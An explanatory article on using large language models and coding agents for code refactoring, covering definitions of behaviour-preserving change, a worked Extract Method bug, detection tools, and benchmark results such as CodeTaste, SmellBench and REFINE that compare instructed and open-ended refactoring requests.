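# Using large language models for code refactoring: mechanical rewriting compared with complex programming tasks

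## What refactoring is and what makes programming work mechanical

Refactoring means changing how a program is written without changing what it does. Developers split long functions, give variables clearer names, merge duplicated code and move code to more sensible files, usually to make the next change easier. In recent years they have begun to hand some of this work to large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and code and can write and edit programs.

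People often call refactoring mechanical, implying that it needs little judgement because the program must do exactly what it did before. On this reasoning, a model can do the refactoring while people do the hard programming. Whether that follows depends on what counts as refactoring and what "mechanical" means, and people use both words loosely.

### Same behaviour, different structure

William Opdyke and Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois first used the term "refactoring" in a 1990 article. Opdyke's doctoral thesis, *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (1992), gave it a precise meaning: the program must produce the same outputs for the same inputs before and after the change. Opdyke pictures a circle around the parts of the program that the change affects. Code inside the circle may differ, as long as no difference is visible from outside. Each refactoring has preconditions,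 which are facts about the program that must hold for the change to be safe. For a few refactorings, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the preconditions hold. Opdyke prefers that a tool handle these cautiously, sometimes rejecting a safe change rather than sometimes making an unsafe one.

Martin Fowler's 1999 book on refactoring added a purpose to the definition. As Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, repeats it, a refactoring changes the internal structure of code to make it "easier to understand and cheaper to modify" without changing what users can observe. To refactor is to restructure software through a series of such changes. A computer can compare outputs, but whether code has become easier to understand depends on who is reading it. Opdyke treated preserving behavior and improving design separately, warning that arbitrary refactorings, even if each is safe,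 are more likely to corrupt a design than to improve it. In Opdyke's view, a tool can apply a refactoring correctly, but "it cannot decide which refactorings to apply".

Even the first half is open to argument, because it depends on what counts as observable. Opdyke counts the outputs of the whole program and excludes programs that depend on how objects are laid out in memory. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026) also counts the errors a program raises, any state visible to other code, and timing. Under this broader definition, just adding a helper function can count as a change, since other code might look it up or override it.

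Preserving behaviour distinguishes refactoring from related kinds of programming work. A bug fix has to change the result for at least some inputs, and a new feature adds behaviour. Migration moves software to another language, framework, platform, library version or build system. Users may want the same results as before, but the underlying technology has changed, and comparing the old and new versions can take a good deal of extra work. Developers mix these tasks. In one of Opdyke's examples, a developer refactors part of a complex class into a separate component, then uses that component to build a new feature.

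### A small extraction, and how it goes wrong

Extract Method moves some lines from a long function into a new function with its own name. (In object-oriented programming, a method is a function that belongs to a class, which bundles data with the functions that work on it.) The Python function below adds up an order, gives members a 10% discount and charges shipping on small orders.

```python
def invoice_total(prices, is_member):
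    total = sum(prices)
    if is_member:
        total = total * 0.9
    shipping = 0 if total >= 50 else 5
    return total + shipping
```

Suppose a developer wants the discount in a function of its own, and cuts and pastes the two lines that compute it:

```python
def apply_discount(total, is_member):
    if is_member:
        total = total * 0.9

def invoice_total(prices, is_member):
    total = sum(prices)
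    apply_discount(total, is_member)
    shipping = 0 if total >= 50 else 5
    return total + shipping
```

Both versions run without an error, but the assignment inside `apply_discount` changes only that function's own variable, so the caller's `total` stays the same. For a member who buys goods at 60 and 40, the original returns 90 and the new version returns 100. For a non-member buying the same goods, both return 100. To fix the new version, `apply_discount` must end with `return total`, and the call must become `total = apply_discount(total, is_member)`.

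Experienced programmers also make mistakes when they refactor by hand. Microsoft's *Extract method*, an undated post by a developer working on the company's refactoring tools, describes manually breaking up an oversized piece of C# code that computed the height of a node in a tree. Each piece looked reasonable after the extraction, but the code didn't work because the new method changed a copy of the height variable and left the original unchanged.

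Opdyke's thesis gives rules that prevent this. The extracted lines must not define a local variable that code outside them uses, and they must not jump to other parts of the old function. If they modify a variable from the surrounding function, the new function receives it by reference, so both functions share one variable. Python can't pass a plain number this way. JetBrains' *Extract Function*, a help page for version 2026.2 of the PyCharm code editor, describes the usual substitute, which is for the new function to return the variable if there is only one output variable. If there are several, the editor may show an error and not extract the function.

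Refactoring can also go wrong with global variables, which the whole file shares, and not only with local ones. In an example from Oliveira and colleagues, a developer moves an update to a global variable into a helper function. If the developer forgets to repeat Python's `global` declaration inside the helper, the program's output changes from True to False.

Even renaming a function can change a program's behavior, as Opdyke also shows with an example. A class inherits a function called F1 from its parent and defines an unrelated function, F2, with the same argument and return types. A third function in the class calls F1. After renaming F2 to F1, the program still compiles cleanly, but the third function now calls the renamed function instead of the inherited one.

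### Code smells and the size of a refactoring

`invoice_total` worked before the extraction, but a developer might have changed it because of a code smell, a pattern that suggests a design problem without being a bug. Kent Beck popularised the term in the late 1990s, and Fowler's book spread it. Examples include a function that has grown too long, a class with too many jobs, and the same few lines pasted into several files. Developers disagree about smells, and a function that one team finds too long may suit another.

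*Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (Martinez, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 peer-reviewed studies of refactoring with language models. The studies mentioned Large Class and Long Method more often than any other code smells, applied Extract Method more than any other refactoring, and used Java more than any other language. Because the research leans towards one language and one fairly small operation, its results may not carry over to, say, a large redesign in C++.

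An atomic refactoring is a single named change, such as an extraction or a rename. A compound refactoring combines two or more that have to go together. For example, if the discount belongs with the code about customers, a developer would extract it, move it to the customer class and update every call. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) is a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, built from 1,099 refactorings that developers made in 18 Java projects. Of these, 922 are atomic and 177 are compound.

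Whether a refactoring counts as atomic or composite depends on the catalogue. Xu and colleagues count Extract Method as atomic. Opdyke, who defined 26 low-level refactorings, lists it as a composite of two smaller ones, creating the new function and then replacing the old lines with a call to it.

### How people and tools examine a change

Developers save their work in commits, which are recorded steps in a project's history. To add commits to the shared version of a project, they usually open a pull request, a proposal that colleagues read and either approve or send back. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 2024) cites data from more than 250,000 developers, who spent 41 minutes a day reviewing and understanding code changes and 52 minutes writing code.

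Refactoring is harder to review than it needs to be because most review tools compare two versions line by line and show only additions and deletions. Moved code therefore appears as a deletion in one place and an unrelated addition in another. A reviewer has to work out that the two blocks match and then find any line that differs.

A syntax tree represents code by its grammatical structure. The line `total = total * 0.9` becomes an assignment with a name on one side and a multiplication on the other, and the multiplication contains a name and a number. A tool that compares trees can recognise the same `if` statement in a new location even when the spacing and line breaks have changed.

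RefactoringMiner, which Nikolaos Tsantalis's group at Concordia University maintains, works on such trees. It matches statements in the old version of the code with statements in the new one, records the differences within each pair, and applies rules to infer which refactorings took place. If a call to a new function has replaced some lines in an existing function, the tool compares those lines with the new function's body, and a good match indicates Extract Method. By 2024 the tool recognised 60 types of refactoring. Xu and colleagues quote an average precision of 99 percent (nearly everything it reports is a real refactoring) and a recall of 94 percent (it finds most of those present). The tool began with Java, and according to *Mining Unity VR Repositories for Refactoring Patterns and Technical Debt* (2026), recent versions also support Python, Kotlin, JavaScript, TypeScript and C++,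 but not C#.

Those accuracy figures apply to refactorings that fit inside one commit. Some developers move a function by copying it in one commit and deleting the original in a later one, and neither commit on its own looks like a move. Chen and Hayashi (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection*, merged neighbouring commits in 32 Java projects and ran RefactoringMiner again. For every 100 refactorings in the original history, the tool found about six more only after merging. About ten of the 100 appeared only in the single commits, often because a later commit had undone or overwritten them. Counts of a project's refactorings are therefore approximate.

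RefactoringMiner analyses code without running it, so the extraction in the faulty invoice program looks much like a correct one. Developers check behaviour with a test suite, a collection of small programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. The faulty version fails a suite that includes a member's order but passes one that covers only non-members. Tests also can't show whether the code was refactored, because a model that changes nothing passes every test the old program passed. Xu and colleagues therefore require that the project compile and pass its tests, and that RefactoringMiner find the requested refactoring in the new code.

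### What a coding agent does

Many of the systems that now attempt this work are coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model takes in and produces text but cannot open a file by itself, so a surrounding program called the harness (or scaffold, in some papers) runs tools for it. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as searching the project, reading a file, replacing some lines or running a command. The model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. For the invoice example, an agent might search for every call to `invoice_total`, read the file, make the edit, run the tests and edit again if a test fails. The loop stops when a reply asks for no further tool, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. At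 each turn the model has only its training and the text the harness has supplied, so its edit won't account for a call in a file that no search found. The harness also controls which commands may run and how much old output stays in view, so an agent's test score depends on both the model and the harness.

### Three properties of mechanical work

When people call a programming job mechanical, they may have any of three properties in mind:

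1. **Specified in advance.** Before the first edit, someone has settled what the change is.
2. **The same rule at each place.** Whoever does the work can treat the hundredth location as they treated the first.
3. **Checkable.** A test, a compiler or a comparison with the old program can tell whether the result is right.

Some jobs have all three. For example, a team may want to replace 900 calls to an old logging function with calls to a new one that takes the same arguments and writes the same line to the log. The instruction fits in a sentence, and the team can check the result by comparing the logs from before and after the change.

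Other jobs have only one of the features that make work mechanical. For example, an expert might dictate, line by line, how three functions in a concurrent program should lock the data they share. The specification is complete, but each edit is different, and a mistake might surface only once in a million runs, so a passing test is weak evidence that the code is correct.

A team may decide that all its error messages should follow one style before it has chosen the style. The chosen style will apply the same way everywhere, but until the team chooses, nobody can write the instruction down. No test can show whether a style is helpful or irritating.

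A programmer trying to speed up a slow calculation can check whether an attempt worked by timing the new code and comparing its outputs with the old ones. But the programmer doesn't know beforehand which lines to change, and a technique that helps in one function may be useless in the next.

How mechanical a refactoring task is depends on the request. "Move these two lines into a function called `apply_discount`" specifies the change, and tests can check it if they cover members' orders. "Clean up the invoice code" is also a refactoring request, but someone has to decide what "clean" means, and the tests can confirm only that the totals haven't changed.

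A change that seems to follow one simple rule can also depend on conditions. Opdyke's example shows that renaming F2 to F1 is safe only where no inherited function already has the new name, so the full rule includes that condition. If nobody has written it down, whoever makes the change has to notice the exception, which takes some understanding of the program.

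## Deciding what to refactor

A developer who asks a coding agent to "clean up the invoice code" leaves the agent to find what is wrong and choose a change worth making. Researchers have mostly tested how well agents choose by taking code that human developers once refactored and checking whether an agent picks a similar change.

### The same refactoring with and without instructions

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the same 100 refactorings in two forms. The Instructed Track provides a detailed description of the change, averaging about 1,900 characters. The Open Track provides only a focus area of about 38 characters, such as "Improve internal organization and naming". The difference between an agent's two scores gives some idea of how much harder it is for the agent to choose a refactoring than to carry one out.

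The researchers, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, collected real refactorings from popular GitHub projects. They searched for commits that changed at least 45 files and had messages suggesting a refactoring. They ranked highly repetitive changes lower, to keep out simple search-and-replace jobs, and had a language model score the rest. The final tasks come from 87 projects in six programming languages. On average, the developers changed 91.5 files and about 2,600 lines. A few huge changes raise these averages; the medians are 73 files and 1,515 lines, according to LogicStar's *CodeTaste* leaderboard page. By comparison, tasks in SWE-Refactor, the Java benchmark from Xu and colleagues, involve 1.1 files on average.

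An agent's change must pass two kinds of check. The first is the project's own test suite, which averages about 1,640 tests per task. Large projects often have tests that occasionally fail for no good reason, so the researchers ran each suite five times on the old code and five times on the developers' version. The agent's version must pass at least as many tests as the run with the fewest passes, and fail no more than the run with the most failures.

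The second check uses static rules, which describe code patterns that a program can search for without running the code. A task has 81 rules on average, about 63 for patterns that the developers removed and about 18 for patterns that they introduced. In one task, for example, a JavaScript project replaces a general function for reading shared data with several specialised ones. One rule matches leftover calls to the old function, `useStoreSelector`. Another matches any new function whose name begins with `use` and ends with `Store`, so the agent doesn't have to guess the exact names.

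The final score, which the researchers call alignment, multiplies the two results:

alignment = tests passed (0 or 1) × share of rules satisfied

An agent that satisfies 60 of 80 rules scores 75 percent if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Leaving the code untouched also scores 0, because it satisfies none of the rules.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax's M2.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder 30B. The table gives their average alignment in percent. The last two columns are for variants of the Open Track in which the agent plans before it edits.

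| Model | Detailed instructions | Focus area only | Focus area, with a plan first | Focus area, with a judge choosing among five plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6 | 7.9 | 15.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 10.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.2 scored 69.6 percent with detailed instructions and 7.9 percent with only a focus area. With 100 tasks, the 95 percent margins of error are about 8 points on the first score and 4 on the second, but the gap is far too big to be noise. GPT-5.2's lead over the other models also mostly disappears with only a focus area, and the only statistically clear difference there is between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 Coder.

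Models lost points for different reasons on different tracks. When they were given instructions, they lost many of their points by breaking tests. Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67 percent of the rules but passed the test check on only 43 tasks, while GPT-5.2 satisfied 89 percent and passed on 76. In the cases the researchers examined, GPT-5.2 made many small, targeted edits, while Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands across whole directories. The targeted edits cost more, at $5.17 a task compared with $3.46 for Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.2 hit the $11 spending limit on 14 tasks.

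When given only a focus area, GPT-5.2 passed the test check on 87 tasks, more than it did with instructions, but satisfied only 10.6 percent of the rules. Its code mostly still worked, but it didn't make the same refactoring as the developers.

In late November 2026, LogicStar's leaderboard still listed only these five models, although researchers had already been testing GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on other refactoring tasks that summer. So the leaderboard can't show whether newer models have narrowed the gap.

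### What agents did with a short request

The case studies in *CodeTaste* illustrate the low scores better than the averages do. The request to "improve internal organization and naming" came from Mockito, a Java testing library. Its developers had split one large package into five smaller ones and renamed several core classes. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 instead fixed spelling mistakes in class names and tidied a few other names. GPT-5.2 satisfied none of the rules, and Sonnet 4.5 satisfied about 1 percent by coincidence.

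Another task, "Update test mocking dependencies", came from the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud services. Mocking means replacing part of a program with a stand-in during a test. The developers had switched from an outside mocking package to the one built into Python, which meant changing the imports in 178 test files. GPT-5.2 changed two shared files and wrote a shim, a small piece of code that redirects the old imports to the new package. The 178 files could then stay as they were, but anyone who opens one will still see an import of a package that the project no longer uses. GPT-5.2 satisfied 3.1 percent of the rules. Sonnet 4.5 updated 144 of the files and satisfied 15.6 percent, partly because the rules required the project's own style of import, a penalty that Thillen and colleagues call "a bit harsh".

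Sometimes the agents worked on a different part of the system. For Bytebase, a database tool, the request was "Refactor routing system". The developers had standardised route names in the web interface, but Sonnet 4.5 reorganised routing on the server, and GPT-5.2 removed some old routing code from the interface. Neither satisfied any of the rules.

The agents did well when a short request left little to decide. The developers of the Go library gqlgen had replaced `interface{}` everywhere with `any`, a newer name for the same type. Given the request "Modernize type declarations across the codebase", GPT-5.2 made the same replacement in 231 files and satisfied every rule, and Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 93 percent of them. The request nearly names this refactoring, which is mechanical in all three senses.

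Planning helped some agents. In this variant, the agent writes a plan, and a fresh run of the same agent carries it out. GPT-5.2's alignment rose from 7.9 to 15.1 percent. On the Amazon task, both agents now changed the test files, and the share of rules GPT-5.2 satisfied rose from 3.1 to 60.9 percent. On Mockito, though, both planned another round of small naming fixes. On gqlgen, GPT-5.2 used up its budget before finishing and fell from 100 to 78.9 percent. MiniMax M2.7's overall alignment halved, and the average gain across all five models was only about two points.

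Much of GPT-5.2's gain may come from attempting more. With a plan, its average change grew from 632 lines to 1,672, much closer to the developers' 1,954. The share of its changed lines that matched a rule stayed about the same, at 16.7 percent without a plan and 15.0 percent with one. If planning had made the agent better at picking the right target, that share should have gone up.

In the last variant, the agent writes five plans, and a judge, Sonnet 4.5, uses the full description of the developers' refactoring to choose the plan closest to it. GPT-5.2 reached 20.6 percent this way. This method wouldn't work on a real project, where no such description exists in advance, but it does show whether any of the agent's plans resembled what the developers did. On Mockito, one did at least in part, and GPT-5.2 created all five packages but skipped the renaming. A more accurate judge could raise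 the 20.6 percent, since in a follow-up check Sonnet 4.5 picked the better of two plans with known results only 71 percent of the time.

A developer could take the judge's place by asking for several plans and choosing one before the agent edits anything. This seems sensible, but the experiment didn't include developers, so it doesn't show how much they would gain.

### How much the 7.9 percent says about judgement

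The 7.9 percent score measures agreement with what one team did, so it doesn't show that the agent chose badly about 92 percent of the time. "Refactor routing system" fairly describes work on Bytebase's server as well as on its web interface, so an agent that improved the server might have done something useful and still scored zero. Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that alignment doesn't capture every valid refactoring.

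The study also has no scores from developers outside the projects who were given the same 38-character requests, so we don't know what a good score would be. GPT-5.2 with a plan would match experienced outsiders if they scored 15 percent, but it would look very weak if they scored 60 percent.

The original developers also presumably knew which features they wanted to add next and which parts of the code kept getting in their way. The agents had only the code, because the researchers removed the project history and cut off internet access to stop them from looking up the answer.

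Some of the rules are also too narrow. The researchers used a language model to filter out rules that enforced an arbitrary choice, such as a particular class name, and a human expert then checked a sample of 30 rules. The filter had kept 19 of them, and the expert thought 5 of those were still arbitrary. But this can't explain much of the low score, because only rules about new patterns have this problem. Most rules concern old patterns that should disappear, and GPT-5.2 satisfied only about 10 percent of those as well.

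The 7.9 percent figure is good evidence that an agent given a vague request will usually not make the change the team had in mind, but it is weaker evidence of poor judgement. The case studies are more persuasive on that point, because correcting a few spelling mistakes is an inadequate response to a request to reorganise a library, whatever the original team did.

An older experiment shows how widely agreement and quality can differ. For *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected 180 refactorings from 20 Java projects. They undid each refactoring by hand but kept everything else in the commit, because developers often refactor to suit another change they are making at the same time. They then gave the file to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and asked for any refactoring it needed.

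GPT-4 found 28 of the 180 refactoring opportunities that developers had chosen, or 15.6 percent, and Gemini found 7. But when the researchers examined a sample of the models' other suggestions, they judged 86 of 112 beneficial. That is a fairly low standard, because almost any long file has a few lines that would read better as a separate function, even if extracting them isn't the best use of a developer's time.

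Liu and colleagues then gave GPT-4 more and more help:

| What the prompt included | Opportunities GPT-4 found |
|---|---|
| The file and a general request | 15.6% |
| The type of refactoring, such as renaming a method | 52.2% |
| The specific kind of problem as well, with an example | 66.7% |
| All of this, with only the relevant part of the file | 86.7% |

By the last row, a person has already decided what kind of flaw to look for and roughly where. The model still has to recognise the flaw, which is a much smaller task than deciding what a file needs. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

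Some of GPT-4's misses had little to do with taste. In Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, a constant called `MAX_CAPACITY` set a cache's minimum capacity, and a developer renamed it `MIN_CAPACITY`. Even with the most helpful prompt, GPT-4 described the old name as a clear one for the maximum capacity. It had apparently relied on the name rather than on how the code used the constant.

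### Looking for planted flaws

Researchers can reduce the problem of taste by starting from good code and making it worse. In *SmellBench*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent insert code smells into seven well-known Python projects, including the data libraries numpy and pandas, while keeping the relevant tests passing. Other agents then tried to remove the smells, with the original code as the reference answer. The 294 tasks cover seven kinds of smell, such as unused code and classes that do too many things.

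Lin and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt. When the prompt gave only the file and the type of code smell, the agent found the right place in 65 to 67 percent of tasks. When it also gave the class or method, the figure rose to 92 percent on easy and medium tasks and 80 percent on hard ones. The researchers don't name the model in this breakdown, but the averages match those of GPT-5 Mini running in a harness called OpenHands.

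According to Lin and colleagues, the agent quickly settled on a plausible location and started editing, rather than searching harder to make up for the missing information. On hard tasks, it even processed slightly less text when it had to find the smell itself. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 did something similar on Mockito, where they worked on the misspelled names and did not change the package structure.

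Finding the right place wasn't enough to fix the smell. Lin and colleagues tested six models in two harnesses, and nine of the twelve combinations passed the tests on more than 80 percent of tasks. Sonnet 4.5 in the Qwen Code harness was the best at removing smells. It passed the tests on 94 percent of tasks but scored only 0.50 out of 1 for smell elimination. A language model assigned that score using a written scale, on which a score around the middle means that the agent fixed the most obvious part of a smell and left related pieces behind, not that it removed half of the smells. The original code scored 0.97.

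Agents did worst on a code smell called Shotgun Surgery, in which one logical change requires edits in many scattered places. These tasks involved 5.7 files on average, but Sonnet 4.5 changed only 2.7.

*SmellBench* has its own weaknesses. Agents had 20 minutes and a single attempt per task, and many ran out of time. The planted smells resemble one another, and the projects probably contain natural smells too, so an agent might repair a real flaw and get no credit. The choice is also much narrower than in the Open Track, because every prompt names the file and type of smell. Even so, the agent picked the wrong place in about a third of the tasks where it had to find the smell.

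### Why fewer smells need not mean a better design

If models are poor at finding what to fix, a static analyser could find it for them. Many teams already use these programs, which scan code and list violations of fixed rules, such as a limit on the length of a function. In *REFINE*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) use an analyser called PMD to list the smells in a Java file. Their system turns the most important ones into a plan, a language model rewrites the file, and PMD counts the smells again.

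The researchers tested the system with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 450 files from 15 projects, which initially had 3,021 detected smells. GPT-5.5 cut the number by 68.3 percent, Gemini by 72.8 percent and Opus by 68.5 percent. On a subset of 150 files, the researchers also asked the same models to reduce the detected smells without the planning and checking steps. The median reduction was 21 percent with this simple request and 100 percent with the full system. The full system also changed fewer lines, with a median of 14 compared with 65.

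PMD's count improved a lot, but other measures of code quality barely changed or gave mixed results. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through the code, fell by 21 percent with Gemini, 7 percent with Opus and less than 1 percent with GPT-5.5. A maintainability index changed by 2 percent or less with every model. A testability index got slightly worse with all three, though not by a statistically significant amount.

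A smell count can fall even when a change makes the code harder to follow. Suppose `invoice_total` had grown to 120 lines and the analyser flagged any function over 50. An agent could split it into three functions of 40 lines, with a dozen variables passed from each to the next. The warning would go away, but a developer following the calculation would have to jump between three functions and keep track of all the variables passed between them.

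Deleting a method also removes any smells in it. Gemini, which had the largest reduction in smells, removed public methods in 71 of its 450 outputs, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 34 for Opus. Code in other files may call a public method, so removing one can break the program. Waseem and colleagues didn't compile the rewritten files or run any tests, so their study didn't measure how often this happened.

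One of the static checks for signs of changed behaviour is hard to trust. It tested whether the models had kept important assertions, which are statements that stop the program if something is wrong. All three models passed on exactly 257 of the 450 files, even though they worked separately and edited in quite different ways. That suggests the result reflected something about the files or the measuring software rather than the models' edits.

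Developers don't seem to refactor mainly to remove smells either. *Mapping Code Smells and Refactorings Accurately* (2025) covers 212,664 commits in 87 open-source Java projects and finds that most refactorings in them didn't remove a smell. A developer might rename a variable because its meaning has changed, or move a function to make room for a new feature, in code that no detector would flag.

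It is unclear how much code smells slow developers down. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of earlier research, finds inconsistent evidence that smells add to maintenance work once researchers account for the size of the code and how often it changes. Large files that change often tend to have more smells and also take more work to maintain, so some of the work attributed to smells may be due to size and frequent changes instead.

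Fowler's definition of refactoring includes the aim of making later changes easier. Researchers could test this more directly by giving developers the same new feature to build in the original code and in the refactored code, then comparing the time they take and the mistakes they make. *CodeTaste*, *SmellBench* and *REFINE* do not measure how refactoring affects later changes.

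## Making small, specified edits with rule-based tools and models

Suppose a developer has decided to move the two discount lines of `invoice_total` into a function called `apply_discount`. Software can make this edit in three ways. A refactoring engine, usually part of a code editor, offers a fixed set of named changes. A codemod is a script that somebody writes for one change and runs over many files. A language model can edit the code directly. Engines and codemods follow rules and do the same thing every time, while a model may produce a different edit on each run. Several research groups have combined the two approaches, using a model to select the change and a rule-based tool to make it.

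### How a refactoring engine works

*An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a workflow shared by the engines in three Java editors (Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans). Engines for Python work in much the same way, so the invoice function can serve as the example.

The developer selects the two lines and picks Extract Method from a menu. The engine parses the file into a syntax tree and works out which declaration each name refers to, so it can treat every `total` in `invoice_total` as the same variable. It then checks whether the selection can be extracted, since half an `if` statement, for instance, can't become a function.

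Next the engine prompts the user for the new function's name and runs a second set of checks for an existing function with that name, jumps out of the selected lines, and variables that pass in or out. Here `total` and `is_member` pass in, so they become parameters. Later lines use the changed `total`, so it becomes the return value. The engine builds the edit only after these checks. It adds the new function and replaces the old lines with `total = apply_discount(total, is_member)`, which includes the assignment that the cut-and-paste version lacked.

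Renaming a function mostly means updating the references to it. The engine finds every reference, in every file, and leaves unrelated functions with the same name unchanged. Other refactorings have their own preconditions. Make Static, for example, turns a method that runs on one object into one that belongs to the class. The engine won't apply it to a constructor or to a method that a child class overrides.

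If the checks are complete and the analysis is correct, the new program behaves like the old one. This assurance is stronger than a test suite's because it doesn't depend on which inputs someone chose to test, but it covers only what the engine can analyse. For example, renaming a function can break a program that looks the function up by a name stored as text.

The menu also omits many refactorings. For example, it has no entry for replacing one project's data-reading function with several specialised ones, as the developers did in one *CodeTaste* task. An engine usually handles one function, class or variable at a time, and the developer must still decide which lines to extract or which class a method belongs in.

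### Bugs in engines

Wang and colleagues studied 518 bugs that developers had fixed in the three Java refactoring engines. In 242 cases the refactored code didn't compile, and in 106 the engine crashed. Another 66 bugs changed the program's behaviour. Extracting, moving and inlining code (replacing a call with the body of the function it calls) accounted for 317 of the 518. The most common cause was a faulty rewriting rule, followed by a missing or wrong precondition. Newer language features caused many of the bugs, since each feature can require developers to add conditions to the engine.

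A bug in Eclipse's Make Static refactoring shows how a tool can silently change a program's behavior. A small program creates an object whose counter is 5. One of its methods creates a second object with a counter ten higher and makes that object print its value, so the program prints 15. After Eclipse applied Make Static to the method, the code compiled and Eclipse gave no warning, but the program printed 5. The engine had treated the call on the second object as a call on the first and rewritten it accordingly.

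Gligoric, Behrang and colleagues (2013) measured how often ordinary refactorings fail, which bug counts don't show. In *Systematic testing of refactoring engines on real software projects*, they applied Eclipse's refactorings at many places in well-known open-source projects. Only 1.4 percent of attempts failed in Java and 7.5 percent in C. Those numbers are old, and they count only failures during the refactoring or when compiling the result, so they wouldn't include a bug like the one that printed 5.

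Silent behaviour changes may be more common than bug reports suggest, because a developer notices a compilation error at once but may never trace a wrong result back to an earlier refactoring. In a dataset of 226 reported bugs that builds on Wang's collection, *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) counts 185 compilation errors and 41 behaviour changes. *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines* describes a tool that generated small Java programs, refactored them and compared their behaviour before and after. Across 153,444 transformations, it found 57 bugs that broke compilation and 63 that changed behaviour. The generated programs aren't typical code, so the proportions may differ on real projects.

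Engines also reject some safe changes. *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025) cites earlier work on Java engines that did this because their preconditions were too strict.

Pomian, Bellur and colleagues (2024) write in *Together We Go Further* that many developers are reluctant to use automated refactoring. They suggest this is because tools that recommend refactorings rely on quality metrics and often pick changes that developers wouldn't. They mention the reluctance only in passing and didn't measure it, so this is a plausible explanation rather than a finding.

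### Codemods

A codemod fills the gap when the engine has no menu entry for a change. It has a pattern to find and a replacement. The following rule, for a tool called ast-grep, would handle the job of replacing 900 calls to an old logging function:

```yaml
id: replace-old-log
language: python
rule:
  pattern: old_log($MESSAGE)
fix: new_log($MESSAGE)
```

`$MESSAGE` is a metavariable, a placeholder that matches any single expression and copies it into the replacement. The rule changes both `old_log("paid")` and `old_log(describe(order))`. It ignores `old_log` in a comment because ast-grep matches syntax trees, not text. It also skips calls with two arguments, which the developer may not have intended.

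Unlike an engine's rename, this rule doesn't resolve names, so it also changes calls to an unrelated `old_log` defined in another file and misses calls made to the function under a second name. The tool doesn't check that the new code behaves like the old code, so whoever writes the rule has to think of these cases.

*Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (Allain, Blot and colleagues, 2026) compares ast-grep with two similar tools, Comby and GritQL. Comby works closer to the text, which makes it easy to use with many programming languages, but it can't always distinguish a variable from a function call. GritQL works on syntax trees and allows conditions in its rules. One of its example rules removes the second argument from a call only if that argument is `None`. Developers can use such conditions to write exceptions into a codemod, but someone has to know about the exceptions first.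 The tools' rule languages also take time to learn, which is one reason to have a model write the rules.

### A model proposes and an engine executes

A refactoring engine can check whether some lines could become a function, but not whether they should. Language models are trained on many functions, so they can make a reasonable guess. EM-Assist, a plugin for IntelliJ IDEA that Pomian and colleagues built, uses a language model to suggest which lines to extract, then makes the edit with the IDE's refactoring engine.

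The plugin asks the model several times which lines to extract from a long method. It then uses the editor's analysis to discard suggestions that fail the preconditions for extraction. A Java method can return only one value, for example, so the plugin drops a block that would need to return two. It also drops single lines and blocks that cover 88 percent or more of the method. It then adjusts the boundaries of the remaining blocks. If the line above a block declares a variable that the block uses, the new method includes that line too. Finally, the plugin ranks the suggestions, mainly by how often the model repeated them. The developer picks one, and the engine performs the extraction.

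GPT-3.5 made 22,741 raw suggestions for code to extract from methods where developers had once extracted code themselves. Of these, 57.4 percent were invalid, 18.9 percent were valid but not useful, and 23.7 percent were useful. In one method from the database Neo4j, the model suggested extracting a block that started inside a loop and ended after the loop's closing bracket. It also suggested the two lines that Neo4j's developers had extracted.

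The later steps greatly improved the suggestions a developer would see. On 122 older test cases, five suggestions picked at random from the model's raw output included the reference extraction 37 percent of the time. Adjusting the boundaries raised this to 50 percent, and ranking raised it to 63. But JExtract, an older tool that uses no language model, reached 62 percent on the same cases. EM-Assist did clearly better on 1,752 extractions from real projects, with 53.4 percent compared with JExtract's 39.4. The researchers had kept only extractions that IntelliJ IDEA could perform automatically, so the result doesn't show how often developers want an extraction that IntelliJ IDEA would refuse.

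GPT-3.5 is now very old, but its successor GPT-4o had similar trouble with a harder refactoring, moving a method to another class. This requires knowledge of the whole project, and Batole, Bellur and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs, IDEs, and Semantic Embeddings for Automated Move Method Refactoring*, gave GPT-4o only the class that contained the method. About 80 percent of its 2,016 suggestions were invalid. In 39 percent of all suggestions, the destination class didn't exist. In another 22 percent, the method couldn't legally move to the destination class. About 18 percent more involved methods that shouldn't move alone, such as one that only reads a field and would have to take the field with it.

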